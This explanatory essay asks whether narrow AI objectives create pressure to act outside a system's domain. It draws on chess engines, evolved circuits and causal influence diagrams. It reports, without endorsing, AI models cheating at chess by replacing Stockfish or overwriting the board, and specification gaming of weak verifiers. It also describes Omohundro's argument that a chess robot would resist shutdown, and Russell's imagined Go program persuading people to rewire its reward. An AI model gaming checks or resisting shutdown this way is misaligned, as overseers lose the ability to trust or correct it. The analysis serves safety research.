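# Do real-world objectives drive narrow AI systems to act outside their domains?

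## The dispute over chess programs and the terms it needs

A narrow AI system is a program or machine that performs well in one specified domain, such as chess, circuit design or code optimisation. The best of them beat any human at their task and do nothing outside it. A chess engine, a program that picks chess moves, does not bribe its opponent or resist when somebody closes the window it runs in. People who work on AI safety disagree about why. One explanation is that the engine's objective concerns only the board, so nothing off the board could help achieve it. Another is that the objective matters little, and the engine is harmless mainly because chess moves are the only options it compares. Both explanations fit ordinary chess engines, but they lead to different predictions about a system that has a narrow task and a wide choice of actions.

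### Omohundro's robot and Broersen's reply

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made chess the standard example. Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its builders took special care, because it would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) sets out the derivation most plainly. The robot has a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome, and it rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins nothing. Suppose the robot can expect W more wins if it keeps running, and someone will unplug it first with probability p. Its expected score is (1 − p)W, so an action that lowers p by d is worth dW expected wins. Self-protection therefore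 becomes a subgoal that nobody programmed. Because the utility function has no penalty for murder, Omohundro concludes that a robot facing a persistent roboticist would adopt the subgoal of stopping the roboticist permanently. The robot would also resist an upgrade that taught it checkers, because it would then play less chess.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced this argument to a single conditional: if a robot's goal is to play good chess, and it plays none when it is off, it should try to stay on. Omohundro also recalled audience members who stood up, red in the face, to object, and allowed exceptions for "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off. *AI prediction case study 5*, a more measured assessment, finds that the argument needs more assumptions before it applies to AIs in general. It uses humans as a test case, since they have goals but are not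 expected utility maximisers and seldom work at becoming more rational.

Jan Broersen of Utrecht University raises a more basic objection in *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018). Broersen first denies that present programs have goals at all, because people write the algorithm and define the space it searches, so the goals belong to them. But Broersen accepts talk of a program's goals as a useful manner of speaking. The main objection is that an algorithm for a specific optimisation problem has no meaning outside the search space in which its designers gave it a goal. More computing power would not help a chess program step off the board in pursuit of a win, because such a step is "impossible by definition".

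Broersen treats two claims here as one. The first is about what the objective refers to. For a chess program, winning is a property of chess games and doesn't depend on any facts about power cables. The second is about which options the program searches. It compares legal moves, and guarding a power cable is not a legal move. Both claims are true of an ordinary chess engine, which makes them easy to confuse.

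Broersen's own example separates a chess program's goal from the options it can search. Suppose someone teaches chess to a military drone that can identify combatants and kill them. Broersen writes that nobody should be surprised when it kills its chess opponent, but dismisses the case as begging the question, because it assumes an algorithm with more than chess moves to choose from, and such an algorithm will of course find more than chess strategies. Yet the drone differs from the chess engine in its options, while its goal is still to win at chess. If that goal had no meaning beyond the moves, the weapon would be useless for achieving it. So, at least in this example, the engine was harmless because its search was narrow.

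Broersen could answer that a goal carried over into a larger search space is a new goal, and it may be, but the difference need not matter here. The result of a game depends on the opponent's moves, and the opponent may be a person who can be tired, drunk or bribed. A drugged grandmaster's blunders are still legal moves, and the checkmate that follows still counts under the rules. So a score defined only in terms of chess can go up because of events outside the game.

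The opposite separation is also possible. A chess app could choose legal moves to keep a paying customer playing for as long as possible. Its options would be as confined as a chess engine's, but its objective would depend on what a person does, and its best policy might be to lose narrowly every third game. The app would affect the outside world only through its chess moves.

Experiments have already produced a milder version of the drone example. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI "scheming", recounts one in which AI agents played against Stockfish, a very strong chess engine. The agents occasionally altered the board in their favour, especially when told that they could not win by normal play. This shows that asking an agent to win at chess does not guarantee that it will play by the rules if it can edit the game. It is weaker evidence about chess objectives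 themselves, because nobody knows exactly what objective those agents had acquired.

Omohundro's chess robot differs from a chess engine in its objective and its search, not only in having a body. Its utility function counts wins over an open-ended future, so the function's value depends on whether the robot still exists next year, which is a fact about the world. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, also defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions in the world most likely to accomplish its goal, so the robot has a wide range of options by definition. Because the robot and the engine differ in both ways, comparing them cannot show which difference explains their different behavior.

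### The terms, for a program and for a robot

To separate these things, it helps to compare a program that plays chess on a screen with a robot that plays it on a wooden board, using an arm, a camera and a clock.

The *domain* is the part of the world, or of a formal game, that the designers had in mind when they set the task. A chess program's domain consists of the squares, the pieces, whose turn it is, the clock and the legal moves. The *objective* is the quantity that planning, training or evolution uses to select a system's actions or designs. Having an objective in this sense doesn't imply that the system wants anything, so Broersen's worry about crediting programs with goals can be set aside. This definition is close to ordinary usage in the field. Stuart Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes a "standard model" of AI in which people define an objective,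 such as a cost or reward function, and the machine finds the behaviour that best achieves it.

A *closed score* is an objective defined only by variables inside the domain. The simplest example is the result of one chess game under the rules (1 for a win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a loss). A *world-directed objective* depends on the state of the external world, such as the temperature of a room or the number of games that Omohundro's robot will ever win. Although the robot at the wooden board has a body, it could have either kind of objective, including the same closed score as the program.

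An affordance is anything a system could use to raise its score. Most affordances in chess are ordinary and legitimate, such as an open file or a pinned knight. An *out-of-domain affordance* is one that falls outside what the designers had in mind. The robot has many of these, since its arm could nudge a bishop while the opponent looks away or knock over a cup of coffee at a critical moment.

An *unmodeled channel* is a causal route from a system's outputs to its score that the designers' description of the task leaves out. Suppose the program and an opposing program run on the same computer. The more memory the first one takes, the slower the second one runs and the worse it plays. The designers described only the moves of the game, so this effect of memory use is an unmodeled channel. With the robot, the vibration of the arm might be enough to affect the result. The coffee cup is an affordance,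 whereas the channel is the whole route from the arm, through the spill and the opponent's lost concentration, to a won game.

The *recorded score* is the value that a physical machine measures or stores as the score, and it can differ from the score as defined. If the robot reads the final position through its camera, a smudge on the lens could turn a draw into a recorded win. Omohundro gives a purer example, in which a register inside the robot holds the number of games it has won. If the robot's utility function is the value of that register, it can increase its utility by incrementing the register without playing chess. Omohundro's remedy is to define utility in terms of what people want to happen in the world. That solves the register problem, but it also gives the robot the kind of objective from which Omohundro derives self-protection.

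It is sensible to classify an objective by the variables in its definition and to treat the way a machine records it as a separate matter. The register that stores a chess program's score is a physical object, but if that were enough to make the objective "world-directed", every score in every computer would qualify, and the term would no longer distinguish world-directed objectives from closed scores.

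An *episode* is the stretch of interaction over which rewards are added up and credited to the actions taken in it, so rewards r₁ to r_T give those actions a total credit of r₁ + … + r_T. For the chess program the natural episode is one game, though a designer could choose a whole tournament. *Myopia* means optimising only for reward in the current step or episode. Omohundro's derivation relies on the system not being myopic. If a chess robot optimises only for the current game, the W in its expected score (1 − p)W is at most one game. Being unplugged during the game can still lower its score, but being unplugged after the last move cannot.

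### The objective as written, as implemented and as learned

A system's "objective" can mean three things, though people often speak as if there were only one. The first is the objective as written, which is what the designers would tell a colleague, such as "win the game." The second is the objective as implemented, which is whatever the code computes. For example, the code might return 1 both on checkmate and when the opponent fails to reply in time. Crashing the opposing program would then score the same as checkmate, although no designer intended that.

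Researchers call the exploitation of such gaps specification gaming, and better models still do it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found it across a wide variety of frontier models, the most advanced available, and found that reinforcement learning for reasoning increased it substantially. Because the researchers had no access to the models' training environments, they could not tell how much of the behaviour came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from the general style of reasoning that such training produces.

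The objective as learned is the one that best describes what a trained system's choices promote, including in situations that training never covered. It can differ from the reward used in training. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) uses the usual term, goal misgeneralisation, for cases where an agent keeps its abilities but pursues something other than the training reward.

A forum post, *Chess bots do not have goals*, uses this to argue that chess programs are harmless. Many utility functions look like "trying to win" when the only inputs are valid chess positions. Few of them would still look that way in the real world, and nothing in the training favours those few. The trained bot does not bait weak opponents into mistakes or seek out extra games, and deeper networks or longer training would not change that, because the training never rewarded that behaviour. A staff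 member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about advanced AI, replied that chess systems are safe because they have a very small action space, "not because they aren't pursuing goals". With so few outputs, one can list and check them all in advance. The post's author still held that the narrowness of the training environment matters more than the number of outputs.

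These positions are compatible. The post is about the learned objective and the reply is about the options, and a chess program could be safe for both reasons. But the post's argument only covers systems whose objective has to be inferred from training. If programmers write the winning condition into a planner by hand, the planner will apply that condition to whatever options they give it.

### The thesis under test

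With the terms in place, the explanation that credits the engine's objective becomes exact enough to be wrong: *instrumental pressure towards out-of-domain affordances arises only if the objective is world-directed.*

Instrumental pressure is the degree to which an objective favours influencing something as a means rather than for its own sake. It is always relative to a set of options, since an objective can favour only an available option. It is also distinct from behaviour. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates two claims in a well-known thesis of the philosopher Nick Bostrom: that certain instrumental values would help with a wide range of final goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. The paper argues that the second claim does not follow automatically from the first, because agents have several goals and will not always sacrifice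 the rest to one. The thesis under test concerns only what would help a goal.

Read strictly, "only if" makes a *necessity claim*: without a world-directed objective, there is no such pressure. A closed score would then be safe in this respect, whatever the system's options or internal workings. One clear case of a closed score that favours an out-of-domain affordance would refute the claim, and the drugged grandmaster already seems to be one, at least in theory.

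People who hold this view often also believe a *sufficiency claim*, that a world-directed objective is enough to create pressure to act outside the domain. Without further conditions, this is false. A thermostat has a world-directed objective, but it can only turn a heater on or off, so it can't stop someone from opening a window. The version worth testing adds that the system's options reach beyond the domain and that its search can find the useful ones. Russell comes close to this version in expecting a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective to acquire resources and defend itself against interference. But Russell has in mind machines that act in the real world instead of on a simulated chessboard, and that change usually widens a system's options along with its objective.

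The answer matters for proposals to restrict general, autonomous AI and leave narrow systems alone. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, for example, would bar systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. It lists "capable but narrow and very controllable" systems, such as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, among the least problematic. If the necessity claim is true, a closed score is enough to keep such a system from gaining anything by outside means. If it is false, regulators would also have to look at what the system can do and how its score is recorded.

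## What a system's search can reach: chess engines and circuits evolved in hardware

Following one chess engine through a single move helps show how much of its harmlessness comes from its search. AlphaZero, made by the Google-owned company DeepMind, is a convenient example because its programmers gave it no knowledge of chess except the rules. It learned the rest by playing against itself, then played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, without losing any.

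### How AlphaZero picks a move

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program encodes the position as a stack of 8 × 8 grids. These record where the pieces stand, where they stood in the previous seven positions, which side is to move, who may still castle, and a few counters that the rules on draws require. No grid records the time on the clock, the opponent's name or anything about the computer.

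A neural network turns the grids into a probability for every move and a number, v, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The output covers 4,672 moves (64 starting squares times 73 ways of moving a piece). Most are illegal in any given position, so the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest.

Then the program looks ahead by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations by simulating them one at a time. In each simulation the program follows a line of moves from the current position, favouring moves that have a high probability, that have led to good values so far and that it has seldom tried. It uses the rules of chess to work out the position after each move. When the line reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network estimates its value or, if the game is over, the rules determine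 the exact result. During training AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move. In a match it plays the move it has simulated most often from the current position.

Every candidate the search considers is a legal chess move, and its value depends only on the rules of chess and the network's estimate of the result. The same network supplies the moves for both sides, so it makes no difference to the search whether the real opponent is drunk or sober. AlphaGo had the same limitation in Go. Russell (2019) notes in *Human Compatible* that when AlphaGo finds no way to avoid losing, it plays more or less at random. It doesn't look for the trickiest move, because its search assumes an opponent who makes no mistakes.

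Broersen was right that more computing power would not change this. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero about 80 thousand, but both examined only chess positions.

Changing the objective would not extend the engine's search beyond chess either. Suppose the programmers stopped scoring the result of the game and instead awarded a million points for unplugging the opponent's computer. Each simulated line would still end in a chess position, which doesn't represent whether the computer is plugged in, so every move would score zero. The engine would have no way to prefer one move to another, even though its objective concerned the real world.

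But the programmers could make such an objective effective without adding any moves. For the chess app whose objective is to keep a paying customer playing, they would only have to train the value estimates on how long real customers stayed. A search's reach therefore depends on how the system scores its options as well as which options it has.

### Objective and search in four systems

A *closed search* compares only options inside the domain and computes their consequences from the domain's own rules or a fixed model of it. A search is *open* if its options extend beyond the domain or if events outside the domain can affect the options' scores. The objective can be closed or world-directed, so there are four combinations of search and objective, and real systems exist for all of them.

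| | Closed search | Open search |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed score** | AlphaZero: scored on the result of a game, chooses among legal moves that it simulates by the rules | Language-model agents told to beat a chess engine: asked for a win, can run any command on the computer that hosts the game |
| **World-directed objective** | A household thermostat: regulates the temperature of a room, can only switch a heater on or off by a fixed rule | Light-seeking robots: scored on reaching a lamp, with control settings that researchers tested on physical robots |

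The thermostat, which has too few options to do harm, hardly searches at all. The light-seeking robots come from work by Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes this work in its collection of researchers' own accounts of artificial evolution. Each robot had two wheels and two light sensors, and evolution set the strength of the connections between them. Some of the resulting robots drove backwards towards the light. Others spun towards it, which worked at higher speeds than the textbook method and left them stuck in corners less often. The objective and the search both involved the real world, and the worst result was that some robots drove in unusual ways.

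The agents in the top right of the table matter most for the thesis because they combine a chess task with options beyond chess. *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, by Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues, describes the contest with Stockfish mentioned earlier, in which language models entered their moves through a command line. OpenAI's o3 model tried to cheat in 88% of its runs, and o1-preview in 36% of 123 runs. In some runs, the models used a second copy of Stockfish to choose their moves. In others, they replaced the opposing engine with a weaker one or overwrote the position on the board. Both o3 and o1-preview tried to cheat without being told that normal play would fail, although two older models cheated only after such a hint. In the runs the researchers counted, o3 never won a game fairly.

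AlphaZero and o3 thus faced the same opponent with the same nominal task, and only o3 had any way to replace that opponent. This is what one would expect if what a system's search can reach determines whether it acts outside its domain. But the comparison isn't clean, because AlphaZero was good enough at chess not to need to cheat, and o3's learned objective is unknown. The experiment also used only one task.

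Even when an option is open to a system, its search may not find it. The models o1 and o3-mini could type the same commands as o3 but made no attempt to cheat, although o3-mini is weaker evidence because it often failed to operate the game at all. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* provides a better controlled test, comparing four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning on the same tasks. The rate of exploitation rose by between 32% and 170% after the training. Part of the explanation is competence, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the more complicated tasks to exploit anything.

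### Russell's Go program that looks beyond the board

Russell asks whether a program could affect anything beyond the board using only the moves it already has. His concern is *wireheading*, in which a machine takes control of its reward signal instead of doing its task. The term comes from experiments in which rats repeatedly pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains, until they collapsed. AlphaGo can't wirehead because its world consists of 361 points, each empty or holding a black or white stone, and includes neither the computer nor the code that decides who has won.

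Russell then imagines a more intelligent successor, AlphaGo++. It would reject the hypothesis that the world is only a Go board, because this doesn't explain what runs its calculations or where its opponent's moves come from. By experimenting, it would work out how its computer operates and infer that other beings exist. It would try to communicate with them through patterns of stones, and eventually persuade them to reprogram its reward so that it always received +1. Russell calls this outcome inevitable for a sufficiently capable system designed to maximise its reward signal.

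AlphaGo and AlphaGo++ can both only place stones, but they use different models to work out the consequences. This counts against the view that a small set of actions is enough to make a game-playing program safe, at least once the program can reason about the people watching it.

"Inevitable" still seems too strong. AlphaZero's training adjusts its network to predict moves and results, and in self-play the board contains nearly everything that helps with either. A theory of the outside universe would improve few of those predictions, so it is hard to see why training would produce one. Messages would also need someone to read them, and AlphaZero played 21 million training games of Go in 34 hours, too many for people to follow. The argument also applies to a machine that maximises the signal itself rather than what the signal is meant to report, a distinction Russell goes on to draw. The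 story better supports a conditional claim, that restricting a program to legal moves may not be enough to contain it if it models the world outside its game and has something to gain there.

### Thompson's tone discriminator

AlphaGo++ acts outside the game by forming a theory of what lies beyond the board. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex ran an experiment in which a search used physics that nobody had encoded in it, without forming any theory.

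Thompson used the Xilinx XC6216, a field-programmable gate array, which is a chip that a user can rewire by loading new settings into its memory. It had 64 × 64 cells, each of which could perform a simple logical operation on signals from its neighbours. The experiment used only a 10 × 10 corner, and a string of 1,800 bits specified how those hundred cells behaved. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes the task, which was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, but the circuit had none, and many people thought that it couldn't be done. Each cell passed a signal on in a few nanoseconds, about a hundred thousand times faster than the tones it had to time.

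The search was a genetic algorithm, a procedure that imitates natural selection. It started with 50 random strings and loaded each in turn into the real chip. The equipment played ten half-second bursts of tone, five at each frequency and in random order, and measured the output voltage. A string's score was the difference between its average outputs for the two tones. The algorithm kept the best string unchanged and bred 49 new ones, choosing higher-ranked strings more often as parents and flipping about three bits in each offspring. It then tested the new generation in the same way. Each test took five seconds, and 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

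No circuit in the first generation could do the task. After 220 generations, the best one did little more than copy its input to its output. By generation 3,500, the best circuit separated the tones almost perfectly, and by about generation 4,100 the last stray spikes had disappeared.

To learn how the final circuit worked, Thompson held cells at constant values and checked whether performance suffered. Only 32 of the hundred cells mattered. Several of these had no wired path by which they could affect the output. One sent its result to no other cell, yet holding that cell constant badly degraded the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that these cells acted on their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

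The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked perfectly at the temperatures in which the population had evolved, spanning about 10 °C, but less well when Thompson warmed the chip with a 60-watt bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he loaded the best string into a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%.

These results bear on Broersen's argument that an algorithm's goal has no meaning outside its search space. Thompson's algorithm never left its search space, because every string of 1,800 bits was a permitted configuration, just as every candidate in AlphaZero's tree is a permitted move. The rules of chess determine what follows from a move, but the effect of a string depended on how a particular piece of silicon behaved, so a designer can list every option in advance and still not know what the options do.

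The result doesn't seem peculiar to that chip. *Evolution in Materio* reports a tone discriminator, loosely based on Thompson's, that researchers evolved in a physical material instead of a logic chip. It separated 100 Hz from 5 kHz, though not every attempt succeeded.

### The evolved radio

Thompson's circuit relied on effects inside the chip and on the temperature around it. In a later experiment, some circuits picked up signals from other machines in the laboratory. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes how Paul Layzell tried to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit whose signal repeats 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally set the timing of such a circuit with a capacitor, but Layzell provided only ten transistors and a board of programmable switches that could connect them in any combination.

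The score had two parts. The first rewarded a circuit for the strength of its output, even if the output was noise, because a random network of transistors is very unlikely to oscillate and the search needed a starting point. The second gave more points the closer the circuit's average frequency came to 25 kHz, and fewer if the frequency wavered during the measurement. This second part counted only for frequencies above 60 Hz, because mains electricity in Britain alternates at 50 Hz and Layzell did not want to reward circuits for picking it up.

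Of 20 runs, 10 produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope, which displays voltage over time, showed only a weak signal whose frequency jumped about. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby PCs. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. They led to a programmable switch that happened to be open, which provided the very high electrical resistance such a receiver also needs. Many of the non-oscillating circuits were so sensitive that their output voltage rose when somebody brought a hand close.

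The radio signals needed to be steady only during the 2-millisecond measurement. A longer measurement might well have exposed them. Layzell had anticipated one stray signal, the mains hum, and the 60 Hz threshold kept it from earning a bonus. The score did not exclude signals from the PCs because nobody had thought of them.

Other circuits depended on the laboratory equipment in different ways. In earlier experiments, some relied on a path to zero volts through the oscilloscope that was measuring them, and they stopped working when Layzell unplugged it. Some of the oscillators ran properly until somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench, even though the power supplies were high-quality and heavily filtered. If Layzell reloaded the same circuit, it worked whether the iron was on or off. But it failed if the switches were set in a different order, so it seems to have needed some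 initial electrical charge that only one sequence left behind.

Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had built its own sensor in this way, and it did not involve a computer program. In 1958 the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask put platinum electrodes into a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a limited current through it. Iron threads grew where the current was strongest and dissolved where it was weak. Pask rewarded the dish with more current when it responded as desired, and after about half a day it could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. The threads were sensitive to vibration, and Pask's rewards favoured growth that made use of this, although the dish had no plan and no representation of the room.

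### Would a simulation have kept the search inside its domain?

Bird and Layzell argue that it is practically impossible to evolve a new kind of sensor in simulation, because a programmer has to specify in advance which features of the environment exist and how each affects a sensor. No circuit could have received radio waves in a simulation that didn't contain any. They also built a simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected in the physical oscillators, but the simulated circuits did not oscillate. In *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* (1995), Thompson, Harvey and Husbands had already warned that an adequate simulation of semiconductor physics might be infeasible, or might take as long as testing real hardware.

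The oscilloscope complicates the argument, because once Layzell knew that the circuits were using it, a standard circuit simulator could represent it as a resistance, and the simulated circuit worked. So simulations can include such effects, but it is hard to know which ones to include, and if nearly all of them are needed, the computation may be too demanding. If "practically" refers to these difficulties, the claim about sensors is convincing.

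It would be a mistake to infer that a simulation confines a search to what its designers had in mind. Lehman and colleagues collected many cases in which evolution in simulation exploited errors in the simulator:

- Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to swim. The program calculated motion in small steps by a crude method whose errors grew with speed, and some creatures gained free energy by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies. Creatures evolved to jump found that knocking two of their own corners together triggered an error that threw them into the air.
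- Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that used longer time steps for smaller bodies. Some robots shrank to a few cells. They sank into the floor between one step and the next, and the correction that pushed them out again sent them drifting across the ground.
- Robert Feldt evolved controllers to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Some produced a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero. The program recorded a perfectly gentle landing.
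- Researchers at the University of Freiburg evolved a player for the video game Q\*bert. A bug that even the game's original developers had not known about raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million.

The collection can't show how common such cases are, because its editors chose the best of 90 submissions. But it does show that a search in software can find things nobody intended. A simulator has properties that its programmers never listed, such as rounding errors, time steps and limits on the size of numbers, and a search can use these as the evolved circuits used stray capacitance and radio waves.

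Bird and Layzell could fairly reply that a twitching creature has not evolved a new sensor. Charles Ofria's digital organisms came closer. Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving faster replication, so his system tested each mutant separately and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating whenever the particular inputs used in the test appeared. In effect they could detect when they were being tested, an ability that Ofria had neither designed nor wanted. Bird and Layzell would say that the organisms could already receive those inputs, so evolution had merely selected from a list of stimuli that the programmer supplied. That is true, and their claim about sensors stands, but the list did not keep the organisms' behaviour within the bounds that Ofria intended.

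Recent systems have the same problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes searches for new mathematical constructions using AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that uses language models to write and improve programs. The paper reports that these searches often needed careful verifiers, because the system would find loopholes in weak ones. One kind of loophole arose when a condition had to hold everywhere but the verifier checked it only at separate points. For example, a function that had to be positive could pass the check and still dip below zero between those points.

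Most of these exploits work only in the program that contains the bug. Cheney's robots would not travel across a real floor, whereas the evolved radio received real signals. Simulation can therefore greatly limit an exploit's real-world effects, but it doesn't always, because a simulation runs on a physical computer, sometimes alongside other programs.

The clearest example comes from a 1997 tournament in a graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin, where students' programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One program was an evolved neural network that took the board as input and output the coordinates of its next move, which could be enormous numbers. Evolution favoured networks that opened with a move extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the game. AlphaZero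 could not have done this, because its output format cannot represent such a distant square.

### What a search can exploit

None of the hardware experiments involved looking ahead. Thompson's algorithm loaded each circuit, read a voltage and kept the strings that scored well, without predicting what the circuit would do. A forum post, *search in territory vs search in map*, distinguishes testing options in the world from testing them in a model. A commenter adds that most optimisation alternates between the two, and that the time and resources each trial takes matter. Thompson's equipment needed five seconds for each circuit, while AlphaZero evaluated 80 thousand positions per second. Searching in a model can be much faster, but it can find only what the model contains, including the model's mistakes.

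The same principle applies to chess engines and evolved circuits. Let F(x) be the score that option x receives when the search tests it. Selection depends only on F(x), so if two options differ only in effects that never change F, selection does not tend to favour either, however much those effects matter to people. Nothing off the board can affect selection when F comes from the rules of chess, whereas anything that changes the reading can affect it when F comes from a voltmeter in a laboratory. The PCs and the soldering iron changed the reading.

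Sensitivity makes exploitation possible, but the search must also have a path to the exploit. Thompson's earlier attempts failed because the score registered only whether the output was above or below a threshold, so small improvements went unrewarded. The finer measurement let the circuit improve gradually, but it also rewarded circuits that merely connected the input to the output, because the measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two tones. The population got stuck on these circuits until Thompson recalibrated the score to give them no points.

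The principle also suggests a remedy. Thompson proposed testing each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that relied on the quirks of one chip would lose points on the others. This would help with any influence that varies between the tests, but not with one that is present in all of them, such as a PC that is always on.

The tic-tac-toe player is a harder case than the radio for the thesis that only world-directed objectives create pressure to use outside means. A defender of the thesis could say that Layzell's objective was world-directed all along, because the voltage of a real circuit is a fact about the external world. The defender can't say the same of a score that records who won a board game, and would have to say instead that the forfeit rule brought the opponents' computers into the domain. But chess has a similar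 rule, under which a player who runs out of time loses, and few people would conclude that winning a chess game is an objective about the world.

The radio circuits also used the PCs' signals without changing the PCs, while the tic-tac-toe player won by making other programs crash. A score can depend on something outside the domain without rewarding the system for changing it. Omohundro's warnings about chess robots that resist being switched off concern cases where such changes are rewarded.

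## A causal test for when an objective rewards outside influence

The evolved radio and the tic-tac-toe player both depended on other computers, but only the tic-tac-toe player won by affecting them. A formal test can make this distinction more generally using causal influence diagrams, which show what a system can affect and what affects its score.

### How to read a causal influence diagram

Influence diagrams began as a tool to help people make decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict how a machine-learning system will behave if it optimises a given objective in a given environment.

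A diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows. A *decision node*, usually a square, stands for the system's choice. A *utility node*, usually a diamond, stands for the quantity that the system maximises. Every other variable is a *chance node*. An arrow from one node to another means that the first variable directly affects the second. An arrow into a decision node instead means that the system can observe the first variable before it chooses. Arrows never form a loop, and none leaves a utility node. Papers such as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) still use these conventions.

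*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who cares about the class's test results and must decide whether to put a lecture online. In the example, the decision affects the results both directly and through attendance. Student illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer's decision does not affect illness.

A model adds numbers to the diagram by giving each node except the decision a rule that sets its value from the nodes with arrows into it and some random noise. The rule for the decision is the system's *policy*, which turns what the system observes into a decision. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility.

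### The instrumental control incentive

Under an older definition, a system has an incentive to control a variable if it would gain from being given that control. Carey and colleagues point out that a chess program would then always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it has no way to do so. A useful definition has to cover both what would help the system and what it can influence.

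Let D be the decision, X some variable and U the total utility. Write X_d for the value that X would have had if the system had chosen d. Then U(X_d) is the utility when X takes that value but everything else follows from the decision the system actually made. An *instrumental control incentive* on X exists if, for every optimal policy, there is some alternative decision d for which

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U],

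where both expectations take into account what the system has observed.

We take a system that is doing as well as it can and change only X, giving it the value it would have had if the system had made a different decision. If the expected score changes, the system's influence on X matters to its score. Otherwise, any effect on X is only a side effect.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car with it. Restoring the car would not change Bob's payout, but cancelling the payout would remove his reason for starting the fire. Ward and colleagues use such cases to define what a system intends. Intention in this sense isn't identical to the incentive, but they prove that the same pattern of arrows makes both possible.

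### The path criterion and its proof

That pattern is simple. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision *admits* an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node:

D → … → X → … → U

"Admits" means that at least one model with these arrows contains the incentive.

The "only if" half shows that there is no incentive without such a path. If the path is missing, then either no chain of arrows leads from D to X, or none leads from X to U. In the first case, a different decision would not change X, so X_d is the same as X. In the second case, any change in X does not affect the score. Either way, U(X_d) equals U, whatever the numbers in the model are.

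To prove the "if" half, it is enough to build one model that has the incentive. Suppose a path exists. Let the decision be 0 or 1, let each variable along the path copy the one before it, and set every other variable to 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X is reset to the value it would have had if the decision had been 0, that 0 passes along the rest of the path and utility falls to 0. The two expectations differ, so this model has an incentive on X.

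Together, the two halves mean that no test that uses only the arrows can do better, because whenever this test fails to rule out an incentive, some set of numbers would produce one.

### A recommender that gains by changing opinions

Everitt and colleagues apply the criterion to a system that chooses posts for a user and maximises clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, because some are more interesting than others, and indirectly, by changing the user's opinions. Since there is a path from posts through opinions to clicks, the diagram admits an incentive to influence opinions. The designers want the system to suit its posts to the user's interests, but not to make the user easier to please.

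The proposed solution is to reward the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions, rather than actual clicks. The numbers below are invented and based on the assumption that polarising posts change opinions but neutral posts don't.

| Clicks per post (invented numbers) | Neutral posts | Polarising posts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual clicks | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Clicks predicted from the user's original opinions | 0.50 | 0.45 |

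A system that maximises actual clicks shows polarising posts because they get 0.60 clicks, while neutral posts get 0.50. To test whether the system has an incentive to influence the user's opinions, we keep the polarising posts but reset those opinions to what neutral posts would have left. Clicks fall from 0.60 to 0.45, so the incentive exists. The advantage of polarising posts comes entirely from changing the user's opinions. The posts appeal less to the user's initial opinions, which lowers clicks by 0.05, but the change in opinions adds 0.15.

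With the new objective, the system shows neutral posts because 0.50 is more than 0.45. The posts can still change the user's opinions, but no arrow leads from the changed opinions to the score. The system still has an incentive to influence predicted clicks. It needs one because, without an incentive to influence its score, it would have no reason to choose interesting posts.

The solution works only if the predictions are about the original user. If the designers trained the model on people who had already scrolled through a polarising feed, its predictions would include the change of opinion. To avoid this, Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw that post alone.

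### What the criterion does to the thesis

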